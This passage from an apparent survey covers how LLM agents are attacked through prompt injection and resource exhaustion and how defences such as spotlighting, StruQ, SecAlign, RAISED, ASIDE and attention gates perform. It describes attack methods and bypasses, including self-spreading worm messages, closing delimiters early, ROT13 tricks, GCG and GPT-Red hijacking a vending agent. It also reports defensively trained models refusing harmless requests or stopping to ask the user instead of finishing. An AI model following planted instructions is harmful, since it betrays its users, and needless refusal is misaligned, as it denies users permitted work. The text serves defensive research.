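| 5 | 45,000 | 13,000 | 16,200 |
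| 50 | 2,700,000 | 103,000 | 362,700 |

Caching cuts the fifty-turn bill by 87%. The cost still grows with the square of the number of turns, but with a smaller multiplier, and the discount disappears if the start of the context changes or the stored copy expires. Caching also doesn't reduce the cost of output tokens, which are the main expense in the attack by Zhou and colleagues.

Published amplification figures are hard to compare because each study divides by something different.

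| Study | What the attacker controls | What the figure compares | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReasoningBomb* | The prompt | Tokens written, with those for an ordinary question | 6 to 7 times |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | A tool server | Tokens written, with those for the same question and an honest server | 66 to 658 times |
| *Persistent Billable State* | The results of a tool | Input over the whole session, with the input to the first call | Up to 14,293 times |

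The last figure looks the most alarming but is the least informative, because long honest runs also produce large increases. The honest fifty-turn run above starts with 5,000 tokens and sends 2.7 million, a 540-fold increase by the same measure. The most expensive attack that Zhang and colleagues recorded cost $3.40 at list prices. The most expensive honest session cost $0.025, but it had a different task. When they matched the attacked and honest sessions and kept both to four turns, the most effective attack raised the cost by only 31%, so an attacker has to keep the agent going for many turns to do serious damage.

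### Loops and self-spreading messages

An attacker can keep an agent running by making its tools appear to fail. The error message is added to the agent's context, and the model will likely try the call again, perhaps with slightly different settings. Each retry is reasonable on its own, but the model can't reliably track the resources the session has used unless the surrounding software keeps count and gives it the total.

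With such loops, the task often fails, unlike in the attack by Zhou and colleagues. The loops are also common in ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues cite AgentDoS, a study that found 36 resource-exhaustion flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. Tools that refer the agent to one another in a circle can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues cite another study that measured increases of up to 142 times from such tools.

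A message can also spread from one agent to the next. An attacker plants text with instructions for an email assistant to copy that text into the messages it sends. A recipient's assistant reads the text and does the same, without anyone forwarding it. Nassi and colleagues cite an earlier research demonstration of this, the Morris-II worm, which moved between different AI applications.

Whether such a message keeps spreading depends on how many new assistants each infected one infects, on average:

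$$R = m \times p_{read} \times p_{obey}$$

Here $m$ is the number of people who receive the message, $p_{read}$ is the share whose assistant reads it, and $p_{obey}$ is the share of those assistants that follow it. For example, if 20 people receive the message, half of them have an assistant that reads it, and a fifth of those assistants obey, $R$ is 2. The number of new infections then doubles every round and passes a thousand in the tenth. If only one assistant in twenty obeys, $R$ is 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. A partial defence can therefore stop a worm, but a patient attacker with a single target would still get past it.

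### Budgets and what they break

Developers can limit exhaustion without relying on the model to recognise an attack. They can cap the length of each reply and the number of turns, $n$. They can also cap the size of tool results, which limits $d$. In the worked example, stopping after 20 turns would hold the input to 480,000 tokens instead of 2.7 million. It would also stop every legitimate task that needs more than 20 turns, and OpenAI's Codex may make hundreds of tool calls for one request.

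Only a cap on total tokens or money limits the cost of the whole run, but it also gives the attacker another way to cause harm. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack that would run up the bill without a cap can instead use up the budget before the agent finishes the user's task, leaving the user without an answer.

Summarizing an agent's old tool results disrupts its work less than deleting them. Zhang and colleagues tested agents using models from two providers on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When the researchers replaced the old results with brief summaries made by fixed rules, the agents completed 10 and 11 of the tasks. When they deleted the old results, each agent completed 2. On tasks with bulkier tool results, keeping the full history raised the average cost by 21% to 36% compared with summarizing or deleting.

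The same researchers combined limits on context size, growth per turn, repeated calls and total spending. In replays, this stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But those attacks were static, and an attacker who knew the limits could stay below them by spreading the growth over more turns.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, try to set token budgets that honest work rarely exceeds. Their system divides a task into fixed subtasks and gives each a single budget, based on what similar work used in honest runs. Before every call to the model, a gateway reserves the most tokens the call could use, and it refuses the call if too few remain. Retrying doesn't renew the budget. The system checks the business's own records to decide whether a subtask is finished, instead of relying on the agent's report.

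Some tokens go into a separate reserve for recovering interrupted subtasks, and nothing can refill it. Every token is therefore either spent, reserved or still in one of the accounts, and total use can't exceed the overall cap $H$. This holds however the model behaves, as long as every call goes through the gateway and the gateway counts correctly.

The researchers tested the system on customer-service tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash. Without an attack, the agent completed 76% of tasks with or without the budgets and used almost the same number of tokens. The table shows the results under the heaviest version of each attack.

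| Attack | Average tokens, no budgets | Average tokens, with budgets | Saving | Tasks completed, no budgets | Tasks completed, with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One huge tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points higher than with budgets | 3 points lower than without |
| Padding in up to four results | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
| Up to four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

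Budgets helped most against the huge tool result, which is also the easiest attack to recognise by size. Against padding, they reduced token use by less than a quarter and left more tasks unfinished. Without budgets, the false timeouts raised token use by only about 22%, but they cut the share of tasks completed from 76% to 43%. Their main harm was failed work, which budgets are poorly suited to prevent.

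Averaged over all strengths of each attack, agents with budgets completed 55% to 64% of tasks when they had the recovery reserve and only 21% to 31% when they didn't. An agent with no budgets had completed 57% under the heaviest padding, so a strict budget with no way to recover prevented more work than the attack did.

Chen and colleagues tested only static attacks, and their design suits routine work best. The operator has to know the subtasks in advance, collect attack-free runs to set the allowances, and have records that show when each step is done. A refund or a flight change meets those conditions. An open-ended research or programming task often doesn't, and its normal resource use varies so much that a cap low enough to stop an attack early would also stop some legitimate work.

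## Marking untrusted text and training models to ignore its commands

Budgets limit what a hijacked agent can cost its owner. To prevent the hijacking itself, a developer can mark the untrusted text so that the model recognises it, or train the model to ignore commands in it. Marking takes less work because it only changes the prompt.

### Marking the text

Suppose the meeting notes contain the line "Bob needs the budget draft." The developer's software can alter that line, or the text around it, before the model reads it.

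| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No marking | Bob needs the budget draft. |
| Delimiters | `<<Bob needs the budget draft.>>` |
| Repeating the request | Bob needs the budget draft. Remember, your task is to send Bob the document he asked for. |
| Datamarking | `Bob^needs^the^budget^draft.` |
| Encoding | `Qm9iIG5lZWRzIHRoZSBidWRnZXQgZHJhZnQu` |

Sandwiching repeats the user's request at the end of the context. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses the term spotlighting for three other techniques, which are delimiters, datamarking and encoding. In each, the system prompt describes the marking and includes an instruction not to obey anything in the marked text. Delimiters show only where the text starts and ends, while datamarking puts a marker beside every word.

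Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested spotlighting on 1,000 documents that each contained a planted command to reply with a single keyword. Without marking, more than half the attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents. Delimiters cut that rate by about half, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and base64 encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo often misread encoded text and did worse at ordinary tasks, and only GPT-4 could decode it reliably.

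An attacker who knows the delimiters can write the closing one early, so that the rest of their text appears to be outside the marked area. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters for this reason. Datamarking that replaces spaces with a mark also fails if the attack contains no spaces. The researchers suggest inserting marks at random positions and choosing a new mark for every request. If each mark is five characters drawn from a set of 20, an attacker would have to guess among 3.2 million possible marks.

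Encoding can even help the attacker. ROT13, a simple cipher, shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. If an attacker submits a command already in ROT13, the developer's software turns it back into plain English by applying ROT13 again.

Even an unforgeable mark helps only if the model treats marked text differently, and a sentence in the system prompt may not be enough to make it do so. Shi and colleagues inserted marks into emails every eight characters and found that the method worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted command. The marks seem to have helped more by making the command harder to recognize as a command than by identifying who wrote it.

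The early results haven't carried over to newer agents. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested spotlighting on AgentDojo with two open-weight models. The attack success rate rose from 39.5% to 43.9% for Gemma-4-12B and barely changed for Nemotron-3-Nano, from 11.7% to 11.4%. Repeating the user's request lowered the rates to 34.1% and 6.3%, but it also interfered with normal work. On one test of tool use without any attack, Gemma's score fell from 57 to 33.

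Role tags also mark text, and developers train models to respect them. This training makes a wrong tag more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the training gives more influence to any text with a privileged tag. The surrounding software must therefore tag all text correctly and stop outsiders from forging tags.

### Training on ranked instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed the hierarchy and built training data for it. They distinguish lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones from those that don't. For example, a car-sales chatbot should speak Spanish if the user asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar.

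To train the model on compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different ranks. The model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For incompatible instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise continue. The researchers treated every instruction found while browsing as incompatible. To produce those examples, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train another model to write injections that confused the original model.

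GPT-3.5 Turbo became up to 63% more robust, and it improved on every main test. It also resisted more of the attacks that Wallace and colleagues left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than the browser. Its general abilities stayed about the same, but it more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. The model is now old. Wang and colleagues' later experiment with GPT-3.5 also suggests that this kind of training can teach a model to respond to suspicious wording instead of an instruction's rank.

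### Separators that an outsider cannot type

StruQ, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, is modelled on the parameterised database query. The application passes the instruction and the data to a front end as two inputs, and the front end joins them with separators made of special tokens reserved for that purpose (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024).

If an outsider types the name of a separator, the front end deletes it from the data. It repeats the search until it finds none, because deleting one string can join the two halves of another. It also removes double hash marks, which had worked as an imitation separator. Ordinary code does this filtering, so preventing exact forgery of a separator does not rely on the model's judgement.

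The model still has to learn what the separators mean. StruQ left half of its training examples unchanged. It added an unrelated instruction to the data in a quarter of them, and a fake answer followed by a new instruction in the remaining quarter, to imitate the end of one task and the start of another. The correct output was always the answer to the original instruction. Attacks with near-copies of the separators succeeded up to 96% of the time before this training and at most 1% of the time after it.

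With StruQ, every kind of handwritten attack succeeded at most 2% of the time, and scores for ordinary usefulness stayed within about a point of those for the undefended models. StruQ did much worse against GCG, an automated method that uses a model's internal calculations to choose the most effective characters. GCG still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama-7B and 56% on Mistral-7B.

### Teaching the model which answer to avoid

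StruQ trains the model only to make the correct answer more probable. Because a language model can write so many different answers, this may hardly lower the probability of the answer the attacker wants. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the model on both answers, teaching it to prefer the correct one and reject the attacker's. A training example for the office assistant could look like this.

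| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Input, $x$ | The user's request to send Bob his document, followed by notes with a planted request to send it to an outsider |
| Preferred answer, $y_w$ | A tool call that emails the budget draft to Bob |
| Rejected answer, $y_l$ | A tool call that emails the budget draft to the outsider |

SecAlign's real examples were simpler. In one, the task is to write a Python function that tests for prime numbers, followed by an added question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. A program can build these examples by combining two entries from an existing dataset, so nobody has to write attacks or judge answers.

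Training then minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer $y$, and $\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The difference $\Delta(y)$ measures how far training has changed the log-probability of an answer. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, scales the changes.

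At the start, the two copies are identical, so both differences are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer by 50 and leaves the preferred one unchanged, the value inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times 50 = 5$, and the loss falls to about 0.007. A change this large is realistic because an answer's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens. In experiments with Llama-7B, the average log-probability of rejected answers was about -140 after StruQ's training and -300 after SecAlign's.

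Chen and colleagues attacked the trained models with GCG and two other automated methods. The table gives the success rate of the strongest.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

An attack counted as successful if the model's response began with one fixed word, a much simpler goal than stealing a document through several tool calls. SecAlign didn't lower these models' scores for general usefulness. But *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later broke both defences with attacks tailored to the models' architecture.

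Scaling the method up also revealed a problem that the first tests had missed. *Meta-SecAlign* applied this kind of training to Llama-3.3-70B and tested it as an agent. When the training examples always put the planted instructions at the end of the data, the trained model completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 59.8%. It had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent's opening context is often the user's request. For example, the model returned nothing when asked to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice.

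The remedy was to put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. The model then completed 84.5% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% before any defensive training. The undefended model completed far fewer tasks, so the training must have changed more than how the model responds to injections.

The results also depended on which model wrote the answers used in training. Meta-SecAlign uses the model's own answers from before training, both to the clean task and to the planted instruction. When the researchers used GPT-5's answers instead, the agent completed 57.7% of the tasks and 7.7% of attacks succeeded. GPT-5's answers were high quality, but some of the training probably went into learning to imitate its style.

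### Training against automated attackers

All the planted instructions in StruQ and SecAlign came from fixed recipes. A model can learn to resist those recipes and still fail against a new wording, so developers began using attack programs that search for weaknesses.

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this kind of training for Gemini 2.5. They generated realistic scenarios, used automated attacks to plant commands in the data, and trained the model on responses that ignored those commands and carried out the user's request. They report that the training made Gemini more resistant without a significant loss of general ability. They also tested the trained model with adaptive attacks, and a later section covers the results.

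OpenAI went further by training the model against an attacker that adapted as the model improved. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) had an attacker model write a conflicting instruction, try it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, read the result and revise the instruction. The tasks were easy apart from the conflict. For example, the system message might require the word "kiwi" in every answer, while the attacker tried to make the model omit it. A short program checked each answer, so the model couldn't earn a reward by misleading a grader model.

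The researchers define the instruction hierarchy by narrowing down the set of acceptable answers, one role at a time:

$$A_{new} = A \cap C \ \text{ if some answer is in both sets, otherwise } \ A_{new} = A$$

Here $A$ is the set of answers that the higher-ranking roles allow, $C$ is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, and $A_{new}$ is what remains for the role after that. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and tool. If the system requires valid JSON and the user asks for plain prose, no answer satisfies both, so the model drops the user's requirement.

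Read literally, this rule for resolving conflicts would not protect the meeting notes. The planted request doesn't conflict with the user's, because the assistant could send the document to Bob and a copy to the outsider. The assistant also needs a rule that text in a tool result can't start a new task or add recipients.

Training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of instruction conflicts from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. To discourage needless refusals, Guo and colleagues included tasks such as one where the system message says a password isn't confidential and the model fails if it refuses to give it. Scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. But the model's answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and its score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

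OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser agent. OpenAI later trained a dedicated attacker, GPT-Red, described in *GPT‑Red* (2026). It learned by playing against a group of other models. The attacker earned a reward when an injection succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. In each scenario, GPT-Red controlled one piece of the context, such as an email, part of a file or a banner on a web page.

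GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers given the same scenarios found one in 13%. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. It got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, sell a newly ordered item worth over $100 for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

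OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In test scenarios kept out of training, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This test is harder than a fixed list of attacks because GPT-Red can revise its attacks after seeing a response. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from this same attacker, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle an attacker with a different style. The figure also doesn't cover indirect injection, for which OpenAI says only that the model scores above 97% on several of its tests.

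An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that imitates a model's private reasoning, exploiting the same weakness that Ye and colleagues studied. The attack's success rates reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI puts the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at "below 10%". That is a large improvement, but the rate for this type of attack could still be far above 0.05%.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it tested for needless refusals, but it gives no scores for either and doesn't say how much training data it used.

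### Keeping the model's ordinary behaviour

A model that distrusts every tool result will resist injections but also fail at legitimate work. Dhouib and colleagues describe an agent that had to change a password and could read the verification code through its tools. The original model found the code and finished the job. After defensive training, the model had learned to avoid acting on tool results, so it stopped and asked the user for the code, even though its instructions were to complete the task by itself.

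The RAISED method trains a model to behave as if the injection weren't there. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, generates a small simulated environment with tools and a task, then solves it. Many of the tasks require the agent to follow genuine directions in a tool result. The teacher then writes injections and chooses where to put them in the tool results, without seeing the user's request.

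A second copy, the student, goes through the teacher's solution token by token, sometimes with the injections present and sometimes without. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_i D_{KL}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big)$$

For each token $i$ in a solved task $\tau$, $q_i$ is the teacher's distribution over next tokens when it reads the clean text. The student's distribution is $p_\theta$, and $h'_i$ is the text the student reads, either clean or injected. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they match, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ averages over the tasks. The target $q_i$ stays the same when an injection appears, so the student learns to ignore the injection and still use the rest of the tool result.

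SecAlign's loss sets no such target. It depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even when both become less probable. Dhouib and colleagues trained three copies of Gemma on the same 5,000 examples, each with a different loss. On 500 ordinary questions, the copy trained with SecAlign's type of loss had moved about 30 times as far from the original model's predictions as the RAISED copy. Dhouib and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this drift causes the loss of usefulness.

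They also compared RAISED with Meta-SecAlign's recipe on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a test suite in which tool results can contain both legitimate and injected instructions. These are the results for Gemma-4-12B.

| Training | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign's recipe | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
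| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

The two methods were about equally secure, but Meta-SecAlign's recipe reduced task completion without attacks by 16 points on AgentDyn, where an agent has to act on directions from its tools, while RAISED reduced it by less than two. Under attack, the RAISED model completed 80.5% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 64.0% for the model without this training. RAISED also cut the AgentDojo attack success rate for Qwen3.8-27B, which was already fairly resistant, from 5.8% to 0.9%.

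The tests measured the defence's drawbacks directly, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would resist a persistent attacker, because all of these attacks were static. RAISED also can't make the student model better than its teacher, the original model. If the teacher misunderstands a clean tool result, the student learns the same mistake.

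## Building the instruction and data distinction into the network

SecAlign, RAISED and similar methods change what a model has learned but not its design, so the model still has to work out from role tags and wording which tokens are data. Other researchers have changed the network so that every token carries a mark of its source, in a form that an outsider can't type.

### One vector per word

A network computes with numbers, so it first looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. That row, usually a list of thousands of numbers, is the token's embedding. Because each token has only one row, the word "send" has the same embedding in the user's request and in the outsider's sentence in the meeting notes. The network also gets each token's position, but not its source.

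The model has to carry a role tag's meaning across all the text the tag covers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that this signal is likely to fade when the model has to summarise a novel, say, because only a few tokens carry it. They add a second table with four rows, for system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output. Each row is a learned offset, which the network adds to the embedding:

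$$x_i = E_{tok}[t_i] + E_{seg}[r_i]$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $r_i$ is its role, and $x_i$ is the vector that the first layer receives. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the new table adds only 16,384 parameters.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with and without the offsets. With the offsets, the average share of attacks that the models resisted rose by up to 15.75 percentage points on a benchmark of indirect injections and by up to 18.68 points on a broader benchmark that included direct injections and harmful requests. These were the largest gains across several training sets, and a later comparison found much less benefit.

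### Rotating the data

That comparison is in *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the learned offset with a fixed rotation. An instruction token keeps its embedding $e$, and a data token receives $Re$. The matrix $R$ splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$R\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -b \\ a \end{pmatrix}$$

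Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and "send" was $e = (3, 1)$. It would enter the network as $(3, 1)$ in the user's request and as $(-1, 3)$, rotated 90 degrees, in the meeting notes. The two vectors have the same length, and they are at right angles because $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 3 = 0$. The rotation preserves the distances between data tokens, so "send" is as close to "forward" in the notes as in the request, and the model can reuse much of what it learned about words. When Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on Qwen 3 8B, 90 degrees gave the best separation.

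The software around the model has to assign the roles, because the rotation happens before the model processes any of the text. An email program can distinguish words from the user's request box from words in the inbox. It passes the network the tokens and a second list, with a 0 for each instruction token and a 1 for each data token. The outsider can write anything in the notes but can't edit that list. Even if their text claims to come from the system or copies a delimiter, the network still rotates its tokens. This protection fails if the software assigns the wrong role.

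### What the rotation gained

Zverev and colleagues used six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Mistral. They trained each one for three passes through 51,800 examples of instructions, input text and answers, none designed as an attack. For comparison, they also trained one version of each model with Wu and colleagues' offsets, and another with only special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which text was instructions and which was data.

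Compared with the special tokens, ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 percentage points on Llama 2 7B, from 68.7% to 81.0%, and by 44.1 points on Mistral. The other models' gains fell in between. Mistral's gain is less impressive than it looks, because the ASIDE version obeyed only 25.3% of the probes in its instructions, down from 45.0%, and the score counts only those probes. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to a brittle measure of utility, since Mistral's score for general helpfulness rose slightly.

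They also tested the models on BIPIA, a benchmark with commands hidden in emails, web pages, tables and code, and on the attacks used to test StruQ. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | Special tokens | Learned offset | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, command after the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
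| StruQ, command before and after the data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement in the last row came from two models. The rate fell from 45.3% to 7.6% for Qwen 3 and from 24.3% to 10.8% for Mistral, while the other four models averaged about 50% before and 49% after.

### Why an unforgeable label does not stop the attack

As with spotlighting, marking the text doesn't force the model to treat it differently. The assistant has to be able to read the notes to find Bob's address, so it can also read a command planted in them. The model learns what to do with rotated text only from its training examples. ASIDE's examples weren't designed to include planted commands, so they gave the model little practice in ignoring them.

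Zverev and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for remaining confusion between instructions and data, using a direction in its hidden states that activates on instructions. In the model with special tokens, 39% of the tokens in planted commands activated it, compared with 15% in the ASIDE model. When the researchers gave the planted tokens the unrotated embeddings used for instructions, without changing any words, the ASIDE model obeyed almost twice as often. This is strong evidence that marking the source of text can affect whether a model obeys it, although the model tested was trained with that marking.

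*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that models with shared embeddings and no enforced separation cannot fully prevent prompt injection. It gives three reasons:

- The model can't reliably recover where a token came from.
- Attention lets untrusted text into the computations that control the model's behaviour.
- Finite training can't cover every way of wording a command.

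ASIDE addresses the first by giving data its own embeddings. It leaves attention open, and it still relies on finite training.

### Repeating the signal in deeper layers

A signal added only at the input can also fade in later layers. In Zverev and colleagues' tests, a linear probe could perfectly separate instructions from data at the input with either the offset or the rotation. In later layers, the probe's accuracy with the offset fell to roughly the level of the model with special tokens, but it stayed higher with the rotation. These layers matter for an agent because that is where Yu and colleagues could change its choice of tool.

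Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add the signal again at every layer:

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the vector for token $i$ at layer $j$, $k_i$ is the token's privilege level, and $S_j$ is a table of learned vectors for that layer. For Llama-3.1-8B with three privilege levels, the tables hold about 400,000 numbers, or 0.005% of the model's parameters.

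Kariyappa and Suh trained three models to resist planted commands, using each way of supplying the signal. Handwritten attacks then succeeded at most 1% of the time, whichever way was used. The results differed under the automated attack GCG, which had these success rates after preference training like SecAlign's:

| Model | Special tokens | Offset at the input | Vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
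| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

In each case the attacker only wanted the model to print one word, in a single exchange.

Developers can also add the signal without retraining the model. In *Semantic Overlays*, Penman (2026) left Qwen3.5-9B unchanged and trained small add-on networks that edit the hidden states of untrusted text at every layer except the first, where editing had made the model worse at quoting the marked text. The edits raised the separation score from 24.3% to 98.8% and cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 12.8% to zero, with almost no loss of usefulness. An attacker using GCG with access to the weights still succeeded on 72% of 50 test items. Training the add-ons against such attacks lowered that rate to 14%.

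Simpler edits worked nearly as well. Adding one fixed vector per layer gave a separation score of 98.4%, though it let through about twice as many attacks from TensorTrust, a human-written collection. The benefit seems to come mostly from marking the right tokens throughout the network, and less from how complex the mark is.

### Limiting attention to untrusted text

Unlike these marks, the method in Zhang, Huang and Gu's *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) restricts attention directly. It uses a learned bias, much like the one Chen and colleagues applied by hand to block injected text. Tokens are sorted into four groups: the operator's text, the model's own output, the user's text and other permitted content, and untrusted data. Each group has its own offset at the input. A learned number scales these offsets so that they still have an effect after normalisation, which rescales the vectors.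 At every layer, the bias then reduces attention from the model's output and the user's text to untrusted data.

Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates near zero on four test sets, compared with 17% to 33% for the undefended model. But in the training examples that contained attacks, they labelled only the planted command as untrusted and the document around it as permitted. Real software can't do that without already knowing which sentence is the attack. If it labelled all of the meeting notes untrusted, strong suppression could hide Bob's address along with the outsider's command.

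Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, let each attention head learn how much untrusted text to admit. If $z_j$ is a head's raw score for token $j$ and $c_j$ is the token's trust level, the head's attention to that token becomes

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_j})\,\exp(z_j)}{\sum_k \sigma(g_{c_k})\,\exp(z_k)}$$

The gate $\sigma(g)$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a head would otherwise split its attention equally between the user's request and a planted command. If the gate is close to 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request gets $1/1.1$, or about 91%, of the attention. Other heads can still attend to the notes. Llama-3.3-70B needs only 46,080 gate values, and the rest of the model is unchanged.

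The heads need different gates. On GPT-OSS-20B, Shilov and colleagues tried reducing attention to untrusted text equally in every head. When this lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 1.5%, the model completed 50.8% of tasks under attack. With learned gates, it completed 59.6%, and the attack success rate was 1.1%. The learned gates also made planted commands look less like user text to Ye and colleagues' role probe.

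Shilov and colleagues then trained attacker models to rewrite injections by trial and error. The best attacker succeeded 99% of the time against the original Llama-3.3-70B, 82% against Meta-SecAlign's version and 1% against the version with gates. The 1% figure may be partly too low, because attackers trained against the gates rarely succeeded and so had little to learn from. On GPT-OSS-20B, an attacker with access to the weights could still reach 50% success, using about three times as much computation as an attack on the undefended model.

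*System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (2026) adds attention blocks that attend only to the trusted, privileged text, and studies how their depth affects the model's use of that text.

### Agents and mixed material

The original tests of ASIDE used small models and single exchanges without tools. Shilov and colleagues rebuilt it on GPT-OSS-20B and ran the modified model as an agent. With no attack, it completed 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks (about 9%), while the unmodified model completed 63%. In one task, it wrote that it was fetching the user's to-do list but never called the tool. No attack on it succeeded, but this is weak evidence that ASIDE protects agents, because the modified model could barely use its tools.

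Shilov and colleagues had a competing design of their own, but they tried eight versions of ASIDE, and none completed more than 11% of the tasks. In one comparison, a model trained on the same kind of examples completed 64% of tasks without ASIDE's rotation and 8% with it, so the examples alone don't explain the failure. Training on agent tasks might help, since these examples were single exchanges.

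The attention gates preserved tool use much better. Llama-3.3-70B completed slightly more AgentDojo tasks with them than without. But on AgentDyn, where tool results contain genuine directions, task completion without an attack fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't determine which outside instructions the user has authorised.

Text that a user pastes creates the opposite problem, because the software will probably label it as the user's instructions, just as it would give it the user's role tag. The software could ask the user to mark the pasted part, but the user may want the model to follow some steps in a pasted email and ignore others.

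Software can sometimes assign finer labels. In one test with web pages, Shilov and colleagues treated the parts of the interface that visitors can't edit as trusted and everything written by visitors as untrusted. A mail program could label the sender's address separately from the body, which might help against the forged records that Choi and colleagues describe. But text loses its label when the model copies it. Shilov and colleagues label everything the model writes as trusted, so if the model repeats an outsider's command in its own reasoning, the copy counts as trusted.

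## How hardened models fare against attackers who adapt

Most of the low attack success rates for defended models were measured with static attacks, which use a fixed list of texts. The outsider in the meeting-notes example can adapt. They can set up their own copy of the assistant, plant a sentence in some practice notes, and reword it until it works. They don't need to edit the real notes until then.

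Write $s(a)$ for the chance that attack text $a$ succeeds against a defended system. A static test reports the average over a fixed list $A$ of texts, while an attacker who can keep trying gets closer to the most effective text that exists:

$$\text{static score} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} s(a), \qquad \text{attacker's result} \approx \max_{a}\, s(a)$$

If a defence blocks all 500 texts on a fixed list, the attack success rate on that list is 0%, but an attacker who finds a 501st text that gets through every time has a success rate of 100%. This can easily happen when developers have trained the model on texts much like those on the list.

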